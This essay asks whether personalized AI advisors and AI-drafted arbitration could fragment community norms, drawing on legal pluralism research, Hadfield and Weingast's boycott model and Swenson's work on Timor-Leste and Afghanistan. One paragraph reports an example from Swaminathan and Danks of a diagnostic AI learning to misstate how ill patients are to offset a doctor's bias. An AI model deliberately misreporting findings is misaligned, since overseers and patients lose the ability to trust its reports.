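# Will personalized AI advisors and cheap AI adjudication split shared norms? What research on legal pluralism predicts

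## What is the worry, and what is legal pluralism?

Legal pluralism exists when two or more legal orders operate among the same people. A legal order here means a set of rules and an identifiable body that decides what counts as a breach. In medieval Western Europe, the Catholic Church ruled on marriage, inheritance and defamation, while kings and lords of the manor applied their own law. Legal pluralism is still common. About 85 percent of Sierra Leone's population falls under customary law, the rules that particular communities follow by custom, according to a World Bank paper quoted by the legal theorist Tamanaha (2021) in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations*.

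People increasingly ask AI systems what is right, fair or permitted, and AI has begun to draft decisions in private disputes. The worry is that these two developments together will divide societies into communities with incompatible rules.

Suppose that Daniel, an observant Jew, rents his garage to Yusuf, a Muslim neighbour who repairs motorcycles, and takes an $800 deposit. When Yusuf moves out, Daniel finds oil on the concrete and keeps the money. Each man asks his AI advisor what is right, and it adapts its answer to what he has told it over the years. Daniel's advisor starts from the written agreement, which required Yusuf to leave the floor clean, while Yusuf's starts from what a reasonable person would expect of a floor where someone fixes motorcycles. Both men come away more confident in their positions. When they ask what to do next, Daniel's advisor proposes a rabbinical court and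 Yusuf's proposes an arbitrator at the Islamic centre. Either forum could provide an AI-drafted decision by the weekend for $20.

Advice and adjudication are separate mechanisms here. The advice affects norms, the rules of conduct that people in a group expect each other to follow and sanction each other for breaking, even if only by being unfriendly. The offer of a tribunal affects the choice of forum, meaning any public or private body to which a person can take a dispute. Both proposed forums would use arbitration, in which a private person or body decides the dispute because the parties agreed to it. A state court will usually enforce the decision, called an award. Courts publish many of their judgments, and a published decision that later courts follow or must address is a precedent. But an arbitrator usually settles only the case at hand and leaves nothing for the next pair of neighbours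 to consult.

Either mechanism can work without the other. If advisors push Daniel and Yusuf apart but the small claims court remains the only place to go, the two men will disagree about fairness but still get one answer. If tribunals multiply while everybody's sense of fairness stays the same, their answers will mostly match. The bad case arises only when people disagree about what is right and have no forum that they all accept. Someone has to learn a group's rules and hear its disputes, so a tribunal has a minimum cost. If AI does most of that work, a congregation of two hundred people can afford one.

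### Who expects division, and who expects convergence

In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about personalized news, that citizens who each filter what they read lose the shared experiences on which a public depends. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, describe the design choice behind the worry about personalized AI advice. A developer whose users hold conflicting values can merge those values into a single system for everyone or build each person a separate system. One cost they list of building separate systems is that different people will see different outputs for the same input. They mention this in passing, as a social complication, and do not examine how it affects a community's rules.

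Their main argument gives some reason to doubt that personalized advisors will simply follow their users. An adaptive system with an outside measure of success may learn to work around the person it serves. In their example, a doctor who wants to perform interesting surgery overstates how ill patients are. A diagnostic system rewarded for accurate diagnoses will then learn to report that patients are less ill than they are, because the doctor will adjust upwards. The system adapts to the doctor without adopting the doctor's values. Swaminathan and Danks add that the obvious remedy, training people until nobody needs correcting, would homogenize the users. People's judgments and expressions would become more alike, which is the opposite of the worry.

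People who expect convergence can also point to the history of tribunals. In her survey *Legal Pluralism*, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (1988) describes Jerold Auerbach's finding that state law gradually reshaped American alternatives to the courts until they resembled courts. Papua New Guinea set up village courts in 1973 as informal, conciliatory bodies, but the ones that the anthropologist George Westermark studied had tables, chairs and the national flag, and their magistrates pressed for uniforms and handcuffs.

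People with similar tribunals may still behave differently, though. Merry also reports June Starr and Jonathan Pool's work on Turkey, which replaced Islamic Ottoman law with the Swiss civil code in 1926. The vast majority of the population kept following customs incompatible with the code. Starr and Pool found slow and partial change. For example, women began to take family problems to court more often.

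### What counts as legal pluralism

Merry, like most scholars, defines legal pluralism as two or more legal systems operating side by side in a single social field. Michaels, in *Global Legal Pluralism*, reports a wide consensus on a similar definition. Merry distinguishes "classic" legal pluralism, the study of colonies where European powers imposed their own law on top of indigenous law, from the "new" legal pluralism that began in the late 1970s. Scholars of the new kind applied the idea to industrial countries and looked for law in factories, universities and neighbourhoods.

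John Griffiths made the new version combative in "What Is Legal Pluralism?" (1986). According to Woodman's *Ideological Combat and Social Observation* (1998), Griffiths was attacking "legal centralism", the belief that law is and ought to be the state's alone, uniform for everyone and run by one set of state institutions. That belief is fairly recent. According to *Legal pluralism, social theory, and the state* (von Benda-Beckmann and Turner, 2018), early empires took plural law for granted and dealt with it pragmatically, and it came to look like a problem only when nineteenth-century nation states tied one people to one law.

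Griffiths distinguished weak from strong pluralism. In weak pluralism, a single state applies different rules to different groups, as when a national legal system contains one set of marriage rules from Islamic law, several from ethnic custom and another from English law. In strong pluralism, the legal orders do not belong to a single system. For example, Boaventura de Sousa Santos studied squatters in Brazil who ran their own legal system in an illegal settlement. It borrowed the forms of state law, which the squatters called the law of the asphalt, but did not get its authority from state law.

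Critics have challenged the distinction between the two. Woodman objects that state law is also a social fact, something officials do and people feel, so Griffiths was wrong to treat pluralism inside it as mere doctrine. Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that Griffiths pictured the state as unified and clearly bounded, when real states contain many internal contradictions.

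Daniel's rabbinical court, or beth din, shows how the line blurs. American courts enforce the decisions of such courts as ordinary contract-based arbitration, without treating Jewish law as law, but the believers who appear before them think they are under Jewish law. The same award therefore looks like plain contract law from the judges' position and like strong pluralism from the believers'. The distinction is still useful in practice. If a tribunal needs state courts to collect its awards, judges can set conditions because they can refuse to help. They have much less hold over a tribunal whose members pay because their neighbours would otherwise shun them. An AI tribunal could be of either sort.

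### The objection that the concept is too broad

Merry asked early on where law stops and ordinary social life begins if every kind of ordering outside the state is law. Tamanaha objects that theorists' definitions of law include too much. One group defines law as whatever keeps order in a social group, which includes manners, habit and reciprocity. Paul Berman, a leading writer on global legal pluralism, has found law in the way strangers wait in line. Another group defines law as any institution with rules and a way of applying them, which includes universities, sports leagues and hospitals. In 2006 Griffiths himself concluded that sociologists of law would do better to drop the word "law" from their theories and speak of "normative pluralism".

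Tamanaha counts as law whatever people in a given place collectively recognize as law. By this test, Jewish law and sharia are law whether or not a state agrees, but Harvard's rules are not. In *Learning and Living Legal Pluralism*, a review of Tamanaha's book on the subject for Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies, Jiří Přibáň writes that the approach is still open to the old charge of romanticism, a fascination with hidden and spontaneous law that neglects political power. Merry guarded against this by insisting that state law differs fundamentally from other forms of ordering because it exercises the state's coercive power.

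The dispute over definitions matters for AI because the broad definition would blur the distinction between advice and adjudication. An advisor that changes Yusuf's idea of a fair deposit has changed a norm, or begun to, before anyone has judged a dispute. That is normative pluralism in Griffiths's later sense. Legal pluralism starts when a body exists that can tell Daniel to pay. Tamanaha's test would miss a dispute-resolution app because few people would call it "law", yet an app that decides thousands of deposit disputes would matter more to tenants than many things that everyone calls law. A test that requires an identifiable body that decides disputes would include the app, but it would also include the sports league.

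Tamanaha's sorting of law by subject is easier to adopt. Community law covers everyday matters such as property, injuries, marriage, inheritance and debts. Regime law supports the ruling power and covers taxes, military service, sedition and borders. Cross-polity law deals with relations between states and other organized polities. Empires from Rome to Britain kept regime law for themselves and left much community law to local and religious tribunals. The withheld deposit is community law, and so is nearly every dispute people would be likely to bring to an AI tribunal. Many of these disputes could leave the state's courts without the state losing its taxes or its army.

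Having more tribunals does not give everyone more choice. Merry describes Keebet von Benda-Beckmann's study of disputes in Indonesia, where people went forum shopping, choosing the forum most likely to decide in their favour. The forums also competed for disputes and used them for local political ends. But state courts there refused to hear women's claims to rice plots because only the official representative of the lineage could sue, so a woman could not use those courts to escape the lineage head's control of her land.

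### Communities that make law, and courts that kill it

Robert Cover, a law professor at Yale, saw plural law as normal. His "Nomos and Narrative" (1983) argues that every group with a shared way of life inhabits a *nomos*, a normative universe made of rules and the stories that give those rules meaning. Communities produce law in this sense all the time. Courts have to choose between competing readings of the law, and Cover calls them "jurispathic" because a judge who declares one reading to be the law kills the others, or tries to.

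Cover's example was a Supreme Court case from that year about Bob Jones University, which had lost its tax exemption over its racial rules. Mennonite and Amish groups filed briefs supporting the university. Theopolis Institute's *Nomos and Narrative* (2024), a short essay on Cover, quotes the Mennonites as saying that where their beliefs collide with society's demands, "our highest allegiance must be toward God". The university lost the case, but the Mennonites kept their own reading of the Constitution, and Cover thought this typical.

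Cover described two patterns in any normative world. In the "paideic" pattern, people share a strong sense of common obligation. In the "imperial" pattern, institutions enforce universal norms and people owe each other little beyond refraining from violence. Brooks (2006), in *Let a Thousand Nomoi Bloom?*, argues that neither pattern exists in reality. Actual communities criticize themselves and change, as American attitudes to slavery did, and people with only weak ties to one another could hardly pass on any norms. Cover had conceded that no society fits either pattern completely, and Brooks replies that in that case he was not describing communities at all. This seems a fair criticism of Cover's sociology, but his distinction still reflects the fact that close communities within a large society can live side by side under minimal common rules. The Theopolis essay concludes that the liberal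 order held together while its own demands were light, and that those demands have grown.

In Cover's account, only groups make a nomos, which counts against the simple version of the AI worry. If an advisor tells Yusuf something it tells nobody else, he has an opinion that his neighbours will not enforce. Personalized advisors can split a society into rival communities only if they give many people in one group the same answer and people outside it a different one.

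### Three possible outcomes

Under compatible diversity, groups keep different rules and still get along. The difference in rules is doing little harm if members of Yusuf's mosque can mostly predict what Daniel's congregation would say about the deposit, and if disputes between the groups still end in decisions that both sides obey.

Normative fragmentation is the state in which groups judge conduct by rules so different that members cannot predict each other's judgments or settle disputes across groups. Such disputes either lapse or produce two contradictory decisions, with nobody to choose between them. Britain has a small example of this contradiction. Tamanaha quotes a fatwa in which the Islamic Council of Europe held that a civil divorce granted at the wife's request is "neither a valid divorce nor legitimate marriage dissolution". In February 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that an Islamic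 marriage ceremony on its own creates a "non-marriage" in state law. A woman can therefore be free to remarry according to one body and still married according to the other. This conflict concerns only marital status, and Britain as a whole is far from fragmentation.

In AI policy, "normative fragmentation" also refers to differences between countries' AI regulations. Those differences cause problems for companies that sell in several countries. They are a separate issue from whether neighbours on the same street can still settle a quarrel.

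If norms were homogenizing, Daniel's and Yusuf's advisors would give the same answer about the oil despite what they have stored about each man, and the rabbinical court and the Islamic arbitrator would reach that answer too. Prediction would then be easy, so a survey that tested only prediction could not distinguish this outcome from compatible diversity. The survey would also have to ask people what they themselves think is fair, and ask again some years later.

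## Why does cooperation need a common standard of right and wrong?

Daniel and Yusuf could disagree about the oil for years without anyone else noticing. The disagreement matters to the street when other people have to decide whether to respond, for example by no longer renting garages from Daniel. One person's refusal rarely hurts much, so several people have to react to the same act. They can only do that if they know which acts the others will react to.

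In *What is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast use a mathematical model to examine whether law can exist without police or any other body that can force people to obey. Their examples of places that had such law include medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush. They conclude that ordinary people can enforce law themselves if they share a public standard for what counts as wrongful. They call this standard a "common logic", and "common standard" has the same meaning here.

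### Two buyers, one seller and no police

Hadfield and Weingast worked in symbols, so the people and figures in this example are invented. Yusuf and another motorcycle mechanic, Marta, each order a box of parts every week from the same wholesaler. A box costs $100, paid in advance, and is worth $130 to the mechanic. Supplying it as promised costs the wholesaler $55. Now and then the wholesaler gets a chance to cut a corner with one of them, which saves the full $55 and leaves that mechanic with a worthless box.

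Nobody can make the wholesaler pay, because there is no court and the mechanics cannot set up an association to impose fines. Each mechanic can only stop ordering for a week. They have no special concern for each other's business, and they cannot meet to plan a boycott.

The wholesaler makes $45 on an honest box. Money next week counts for a little less than money now, and the discount factor measures how much less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a boycott by one mechanic next week costs the wholesaler $40.50 in today's money. Cheating saves $55, so the wholesaler cheats. If both mechanics stay away it loses $81, and cheating no longer pays. In symbols, with P for the price, c for the seller's cost and δ for the discount factor, a one-week boycott works only if both buyers join when

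δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

With these prices, that is true for any cost between about $47 and $64.

Marta might be able to deter the wholesaler alone by staying away for two weeks, since it would lose about $77, more than it saved by cheating her. Hadfield and Weingast exclude this by considering only one-week boycotts, though they also give some reasons to prefer joint action. Two buyers who leave for one week do more damage than one who leaves for two, because a loss in the second week is further off and so matters less to the wholesaler. A lone boycotter also protects nobody else. Still, the need for both buyers is partly an assumption, and it fits best where the victim has no further business to withhold. Yusuf, for example, has already moved out of Daniel's garage, so only future tenants can make Daniel regret keeping the deposit.

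### When the buyers disagree about what cheating is

Earlier models of boycotts, such as Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of medieval merchants, mostly assumed that everyone agrees on what cheating is. Hadfield and Weingast drop that assumption. In their model, each buyer has a private way of judging deliveries that nobody else can practically work out. For example, two mechanics, Yusuf and Marta, might buy from the same wholesaler. Yusuf promises his customers new parts, so he can't use a refurbished clutch. Marta restores old motorcycles and is happy to get one, but she plans her work to the day, so she loses a job if a delivery comes two days late. Both mechanics can see every delivery, but neither can tell from this whether the wholesaler has wronged the other.

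They could try to boycott whenever either of them felt cheated, but the threat would not be believable. Once Marta's box has arrived late, her money is gone, and she would lose another week's business by boycotting without changing what the wholesaler does after that. The wholesaler also cannot avoid offences it cannot foresee. Even if Marta announced each grievance as it arose, the wholesaler would still not know in advance which deliveries she would object to.

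Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a third party whose only power is to classify acts as wrongful or not. Their examples include the English common law, rabbinical teachings, a village's customs as its elders state them, and the Archbishop of Hamburg. Suppose the parts trade has Ines, a retired mechanic who publishes her rulings on complaints. If Marta complains about a delivery and Ines rules it wrongful, both mechanics stay away from the wholesaler the next week. The wholesaler can read the rulings too, so it avoids deliveries that Ines would rule wrongful.

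### How closely the standard must fit

Neither mechanic will always agree with Ines. Hadfield and Weingast define convergence as the chance that, when the wholesaler could do something a buyer considers wrongful, the act is also wrongful under the common standard. If Yusuf's convergence is 1, Ines would rule against everything he regards as cheating, and if it is 0, she would rule against none of it.

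Suppose there is a 0.1 chance each week that the wholesaler can cheat a given mechanic. Without any deterrence, Yusuf gets a good box nine weeks out of ten, so he gains an average of 0.9 × $130 − $100, or $17 a week. He gives this up in any week he boycotts. Full protection from cheating would add a tenth of $130, or $13 a week, to his average gain. A standard with a convergence of 0.5 would add half of that.

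A 2011 draft of *What is Law?* describes how such a boycott could begin. One buyer stops ordering for two weeks and announces which standard the boycott is based on. The other buyer joins in the second week if that standard suits them well enough. From the third week on, the seller expects both buyers to boycott after any breach, and so stops breaching.

If Yusuf is the one who starts, he gives up $17 this week and $17 next week, or $32.30 in today's money. Full protection from the third week onwards, for ever, would be worth $105.30 today. He has to reduce that figure twice, once for the convergence r and once for the chance p that Marta joins him. He should start only if r × p is at least 32.30 ÷ 105.30, or about 0.307. With V for the value of a good box and θ for the chance of being cheated, the general condition is

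r ≥ (1/p) × (1 − δ²)/δ² × ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV).

If Yusuf thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Marta will join, he needs a convergence of at least 0.61, meaning that Ines must be ready to condemn about six in ten of the acts he would call cheating. If he puts the chance at 0.3, he would need a convergence of 1.02, which is impossible, so he won't start however good the standard is.

Marta's decision is easier because Yusuf has already acted by the time she joins. She gives up only one week's $17 in return for protection worth up to $117, so a convergence of 0.145 is enough for her. The published article leaves out who goes first. In that version, both buyers already have a standard, and each decides whether to keep enforcing it. The condition for doing so is the same as Marta's if each buyer is sure of the other, and it becomes stricter as they become less sure. The 0.145 figure therefore fits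 both versions, but 0.307 applies only to the draft.

These thresholds move a lot with circumstances. If the wholesaler could cheat each mechanic one week in five, Yusuf's average gain without protection would be only $4 a week, and his threshold would fall from 0.307 to 0.036. If the mechanics cared less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.8, it would rise to 0.74. People who are badly off without a common standard will accept one further from their own views than people who get along fairly well without one.

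It may still seem odd that Yusuf would boycott over a wrong done to Marta, since the boycott costs him $17 and his own box was fine. Hadfield and Weingast argue that others can't see his private judgment, so they can tell only from his behaviour whether he still supports the standard. If he keeps ordering, Marta concludes that he has given up on it. She stops boycotting too, and the wholesaler goes back to cheating them both. Yusuf accepts the $17 loss to prevent that. The boycott also deters the wholesaler only if it expects the mechanics to take part. If it thinks each mechanic is only 60 percent likely to stay away, its expected loss is $48.60, and cheating is profitable again.

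Real people are probably more willing to punish than these mechanics are. Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in many cultures where people paid to punish someone who had broken a norm, with no material benefit to themselves. This willingness would make boycotts easier to start, but people would still need to agree on which acts to punish, because two people who want to punish different acts can't deter the wholesaler.

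In the model, AI advice could also do damage by making Yusuf and Marta surer of their separate ideas about fair dealing. Convergence would then fall for both of them, even if Ines's rulings stayed the same. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, accept that private judgments can differ so much that no workable standard exists. In the example, this would happen if every standard that satisfied Yusuf left Marta below 0.145.

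### What the standard has to be like

Hadfield and Weingast derive the features of a workable standard from what a buyer needs to know before giving up $17 to join a boycott. The buyer benefits only in future weeks, so the standard must be stable enough for the buyer to predict future rulings. If Ines might reverse herself next month, the buyer can expect little benefit from a boycott today.

The standard must also be general. Ines does not know what Yusuf will care about next year, and he may be the only one who can foresee it. A principle he can apply to new cases, such as a rule that parts sold as new must be new, would help him much more than a list of past decisions about particular boxes. He will still sometimes face a case that nobody expected, so the process has to be open, giving him a chance to present his facts and argue that the principle covers them. Ines should also reason in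 a way that other people could reproduce, and she should have no stake in the result, because a private interest would make her rulings harder to predict.

Uniqueness is the most demanding requirement, and it matters most for fragmentation. Suppose a second retired mechanic starts publishing rulings and disagrees with Ines about refurbished parts. The wholesaler sends Yusuf a refurbished clutch, Ines rules against it, and Marta keeps ordering. Yusuf can no longer tell from Marta's orders whether she has given up on boycotts or is following the other expert. Yusuf and Marta must both consult the same source, and each must know that the other does, know that the other knows it, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast infer that there has to be one final authority for settling doubtful cases. In medieval Iceland this was an official called the Law Speaker, and in a complex modern legal system it is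 usually a single supreme court.

Hadfield and Weingast proved in 2012 that a clear and unique standard is enough to support the boycott, but not that an unclear one must fail. They call the limits on ambiguity a conjecture, although they expect them to be tight. Their 2014 review goes further than the proof by presenting the whole set of features as necessary for a legal order to form. The case for requiring convergence is stronger, because a buyer whose convergence is below the threshold loses money by boycotting.

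A standard tailored to one buyer fails for the same reason. Suppose Marta announces a boycott under a standard that covers only late deliveries, which suits her perfectly. Yusuf doesn't mind late deliveries, so his convergence is zero and he keeps ordering. The wholesaler can ignore a boycott by Marta alone. She would do better to support a standard that fits her less well but also covers Yusuf's complaints about refurbished parts. They can reach this compromise even if neither of them cares about fairness.

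However, the protection extends only to people whose help is needed. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a seller with three buyers, two members of an elite and a peasant. If the elite pair can deter the seller by themselves, the model allows them to keep a standard that ignores wrongs to the peasant. *Blogging the ARPS* (2014), a sympathetic critique on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues that a working legal order can exist alongside lawless power, as the ordinary English courts once existed alongside the Star Chamber. On this view, Hadfield and Weingast explain legal order but not the rule of law, which also requires that officials have no other, unlawful way to punish people. This seems right, and it makes avoiding fragmentation a modest goal, since a society can have a single common standard and still treat many of its members badly.

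### How groups can keep standards of their own

People need a single standard only for acts they have to police together, so Yusuf can follow one standard in the parts trade and others elsewhere. His mosque can have rules about borrowing at interest, and Ines has no reason to care. Hadfield and Weingast, in their 2014 review, reject the idea that law must cover everything or be supreme within a territory. A merchants' guild or a trade fair can have its own legal order.

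Problems arise when two groups' standards cover the same act. Suppose the mosque tells its members to avoid the wholesaler because it charges interest on late payments, which Ines allows. Yusuf stops ordering from it. Marta now has to guess whether he is following his mosque or punishing a breach of the trade's rules that she has missed. The wholesaler has to guess too, and it has less reason to obey Ines if customers leave anyway.

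One remedy is another institution that decides which group's standard governs which acts. American constitutional law does this for religious groups. A congregation may shun a member for immodest dress or for sex before marriage, but it may not physically abuse children, even if its own rules allow it. The Bob Jones University case likewise settled whose rules governed the tax exemption.

Such an institution greatly reduces how much people have to agree on. Daniel and Yusuf can disagree about whether oil on a garage floor is ordinary wear, as long as they accept the same body for deposit disputes between members of different congregations and the neighbours know that they do. The 2012 model has no such second layer, but its reasoning extends easily to one. A group will respect the institution that draws the boundaries only if it can accept enough of the results. A congregation that lost every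 case about its own affairs would have little reason to help enforce the boundaries against anyone else.

### How far to trust a model with two buyers

The proof covers two buyers, and the boycott fails unless both take part. With ten mechanics, any two could still impose the $81 loss, so each can hope that two others will do it. Economists call this free riding. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge the problem. They expect, but have not proved, that the arrangement will survive in groups small enough for people to notice one member's absence, because anyone who sits out a boycott still weakens the others' confidence in the standard.

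Large numbers cause a different problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson modelled informal trading networks without enforceable contracts. As the pool of possible partners grows, a trader becomes less likely to deal with any particular one again, so the threat to withdraw future business becomes less effective. This limits how many partners a trader can cooperate with. Together, the two problems suggest that unaided boycotts can work in villages, trades and congregations, but that a country needs something more. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that free riding is a main reason why states took over enforcement.

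A common standard among neighbours might seem unnecessary if the state enforces the rules. *The rule of law and game theory* (2014), a post on the blog Political Economy in Public, makes this objection bluntly. People drive on the same side of the road because everyone gains by matching everyone else, and police hardly matter. But a driver may gain by speeding whatever others do, and cameras and licence points clearly change that calculation. The blogger thinks that Hadfield and Weingast treat all rules as if they worked like the rule about which side to drive on.

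The criticism only partly applies. In the model, the people who have to coordinate are the ones who punish. The wholesaler gains by cheating, just as the driver gains by speeding, and the buyers don't simply want to match each other, since a boycott costs them money. But the criticism is right about cameras. A fine arrives whatever the neighbours think of speeding, and a small claims judgment can likewise make Daniel return the deposit even if the whole street takes his side.

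Hadfield and Weingast accept that most countries combine official and private enforcement. They doubt that force alone could support a legal order, because watching everyone is expensive and somebody has to watch the enforcers. According to Econlib, they argue in a later paper that the rule of law is stable only where private people do a substantial share of the enforcing. In the 2014 review, they also argue that a government that could enforce anything would not need to make its rules general, stable or open, because it would not depend on anyone's cooperation. I find this argument more interesting than the one about cost.

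 That argument gives governments a reason to care about losing willing cooperation, even where they could manage for a while without it.

A larger gap is that the model does not explain how people come to share one standard instead of another. Truth on the Market's summary of *What is Law?* calls the article an existence proof, meaning that it shows such an order is possible without predicting when one will appear. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017), an essay on two books that explain law in a similar way, argues that this weakness is general. Game theory can show why self-interested people might obey the law, but it cannot predict the size or shape of the groups that end up cooperating.

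Fragmentation depends on how many people share each standard, but Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 model does not predict this. In the model, a single standard shared by a whole country could be stable, and so could a thousand standards, each shared by one congregation. They leave the choice of a standard to future work, but conjecture that where people can choose among institutions, as in medieval Europe, those with clear and consistent rulings will tend to win. This is plausible, but an institution could also win customers by flattering them, and the model cannot rule that out because nobody in it chooses an institution.

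Their 2014 review gives a reason to expect slow change. People benefit from a working set of norms and hesitate to switch when they are unsure whether others will. This protects an established standard, since a new tribunal has to convince people that their neighbours will follow it too. The same caution makes a lost standard hard to replace. Everyone might prefer to have one again, but somebody has to go first, and that person is in the same position as Yusuf when he thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that Marta will join.

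## When do several legal orders coexist, and when do they clash?

In developing countries, people settle an estimated 80 to 90 percent of their disputes outside state courts, so most of them live with more than one body that could rule on the same act. This situation kept Yusuf and Marta from coordinating a boycott, yet many of these countries are still peaceful. In *Legal Pluralism in Theory and Practice*, Swenson (2018) sorts these countries by how the state and the other legal orders treat each other, and examines what moves a country from one type to another.

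### Four kinds of relationship

The worst relationship is combative. The state and its rivals deny each other's right to exist and try to discredit or destroy each other. This usually means war, but not always. For example, opponents of apartheid in South Africa set up their own courts and policing because they rejected the state's.

If the state and nonstate authorities tolerate each other, the type of pluralism depends on whether the nonstate authorities see the state as legitimate and will generally work with it. If they don't, pluralism is competitive. In competitive pluralism, tribal elders or religious judges often clash with the state and deal with it when it suits them, but they don't try to replace it. Criminal organizations that run their own order and evade the law also fit this category. Swenson regards competitive pluralism as the normal condition after a war. If the nonstate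 authorities do accept the state, pluralism is cooperative, and the remaining disputes are mostly about values, such as women's rights.

The last test is whether the nonstate authorities can successfully refuse a state decision. They can under cooperative pluralism but not under complementary pluralism, because there they work under the state's authority and largely depend on its courts for enforcement. American arbitration is an example of complementary pluralism.

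These names describe only how the authorities relate to each other and are not ratings. Swenson, for example, lists Zimbabwe after 1980 as cooperative. A country can have two of these relationships at once, as Afghanistan did when its government competed with tribal authorities and fought the Taliban.

### Five things a state can do

Suppose a council of elders hears a village's land disputes and gives widows nothing. The state could outlaw the council or arrest its members, which Swenson calls repression. Or it could use subsidization, leaving the council alone and spending money on its own courts so that widows have somewhere better to go.

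The other three strategies change what the council does. Under bridging, the state sorts cases between the two systems. Murders must go to court, small quarrels stay in the village, and paralegals help people find the right system. The elders still decide their share as they like. Under harmonization, the state presses the elders to decide differently, for example by training them to respect a widow's claim. Under incorporation, the council becomes part of the state's system, perhaps as a lowest court whose rulings a judge can review.

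Bridging, harmonization and incorporation work only if the elders cooperate, so they are of little use against an enemy. Subsidization needs nobody's consent and is by far the most common strategy. Repression needs force, and Swenson doubts that force alone can give a state lasting control of the law. Botswana could outlaw unofficial forums fairly peacefully, but only a state that is already dominant can do that.

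The four types don't explain much by themselves. Calling a country cooperative only means that its elders work with the state. Any explanation of why they do has to come from what the state and the elders did.

### Timor-Leste and Afghanistan

Timor-Leste and Afghanistan both began the 2000s with new governments, ruined infrastructure, a lot of foreign help and competitive legal pluralism. Timor-Leste's pluralism became cooperative within about ten years, while Afghanistan's became combative.

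After four centuries of Portuguese rule and a brutal Indonesian occupation, the people of Timor-Leste saw courts as tools of whoever was in power. When the country became independent in 2002, the government and its foreign donors concentrated on building courts. In 2005 every Timorese court official appointed by the UN was evaluated, and none kept the job. Foreigners ran the courts while a new Legal Training Centre prepared replacements. By 2012 nearly all the judges were Timorese and the backlog had shrunk, but trials were still slow and often held in Portuguese, which most people can't understand.

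The government also changed the village councils through what Swenson calls "stealth incorporation". A 2004 law introduced elections for the chiefs who led them, and villagers voted in 2004–05 and again in 2009. The courts took violent crime cases, and the councils kept most civil disputes and petty offences. From 2009 the chiefs also had to draw up yearly development plans, so their voters came to expect them to bring in state money. The chiefs came to see election as the source of their authority.

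This arrangement worked only where the chiefs accepted it. Domestic violence is a public crime in Timor-Leste, but the councils continued to settle most cases, including those of many victims who would have preferred a court. Swenson concludes that the chiefs kept an effective veto over state law.

Between 1923 and 1978, Afghan rulers demanded loyalty from tribal leaders but largely left local disputes to them. Pashtuns took these disputes to assemblies called *jirgas*, and other groups took them to councils called *shuras*. The government that replaced the Taliban in 2001 neither won over the tribal leaders nor offered decent courts. The United States alone gave the justice sector more than $1 billion during Hamid Karzai's presidency, but the American inspector general for reconstruction found no notable improvement. American programmes also set up new shuras to compete with the Taliban,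 but these gave money and power to people with little local support.

Officials showed little interest in the tribal forums until 2009. A 2010 draft law would have confined them to civil disputes and minor juvenile offences that state bodies referred to them, and people who broke its rules could have faced prosecution. Hardly anyone had consulted the tribal leaders. The Ministry of Women's Affairs and the Human Rights Commission also opposed the bill because it would have given official standing to forums that violated human rights. The bill went no further, and officials were still debating such rules when the republic fell in August 2021, according to Swenson's *How Legal Pluralism Can Subvert or Support the Rule of Law* (2022).

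The Taliban ran courts that were cheap and quick, took few bribes and enforced their decisions. These courts were also brutal, and fair only in comparison with the state's. The government and foreign forces tried to destroy the Taliban courts, and the Taliban assassinated state judges.

Swenson attributes the difference largely to policy. Timorese leaders had earned respect in the independence struggle, and they offered the chiefs a role they could accept. Karzai's government tried to dictate to tribal leaders while its own courts preyed on the public.

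Both countries started from competitive pluralism, so the comparison shows that it can lead either way, but not which difference between them mattered. Timor-Leste had only about a million people, its chiefs had largely been on the same side as its new government, and it had no armed rival running courts. Electing chiefs might have achieved nothing in southern Afghanistan. Swenson also chose both cases knowing how they had turned out, and had worked on justice programmes in both countries, which may encourage a belief that programmes matter. Tamanaha (2012), in *The rule of law and legal pluralism in development*, warns against applying such lessons everywhere, since what matters on isolated Pacific islands may not apply in rural Africa.

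The comparison within Afghanistan is perhaps more informative, because state courts and Taliban courts served the same population in the same years. Many people preferred the courts that reached a decision and enforced it. Even this comparison is imperfect, since each side was using violence against the other.

### Who gains from a choice of forum

Forum shopping, or choosing the forum most likely to decide in one's favour, has a bad reputation partly because rich and well-connected people are good at it. In parts of Africa, powerful people used customary law to claim large tracts of land and then hurried to register them as freehold under state law. Different forums can also rule differently on the same act, which makes it harder to know in advance what counts as a wrong.

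But a weak party can also choose between forums. Aldashev, Chaara and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Law as a Magnet to Reform Unfair Customs*, retell a case from Badiari, a village in Mali. An association of Dogon elders there heavily fined herders from another people, the Fulani, for breaking even small branches off the village's trees. One herder went to a state court, and the judge ruled that the association had overstepped its powers. The herder risked little by going to court, because the Fulani came to Badiari for only part of the year and were little involved in village life, so the elders had little to withhold from them.

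Someone who lives in the village all year has more to lose. Aldashev and colleagues built an economic model of that person's choice. In the model, a customary judge, such as a chief, rules on a dispute between a member of the local elite and a "commoner", meaning anyone whose interests custom ignores. Either can then go to a state court, but the village shuns whoever does.

Take a widow and her late husband's brothers, who both claim his field. The figures here are invented. Custom would give her 10 percent of the field, and a state court would give her 60 percent on average. Fees and travel would cost her the equivalent of 10 percent of the field, and losing the company and help of the village would cost another 20 percent. That leaves her 30 percent ahead, so she will accept any ruling from the chief that gives her at least 30 percent. With f for the court's expected award, t for the cost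 of going to court and Q for the value of village life, the smallest award she will accept from the chief is

f − t − Q.

This formula leaves out the risk of going to court. In the full model, the widow dislikes risk, so an unpredictable court makes her willing to settle for less.

The chief would rather give her 10 percent. But he gains prestige when nobody challenges his ruling, and he loses something if the village shuns her. Suppose he would award up to 40 percent to keep her from going to court. He awards her 30 percent, she accepts, and the case never reaches the state court. A count of court cases would show no effect of state law in the village, although it tripled her share. Aldashev and colleagues call this the magnet effect.

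The law's effect on custom depends on how far apart the two are. If the court would award the widow only 35 percent, she would accept 5 percent from the chief, and he could stick to custom. If it would award 80 percent, she would hold out for 50, which is more than he will concede. She would then go to court, and the next widow would face the same custom, because the law was too far from it to change it.

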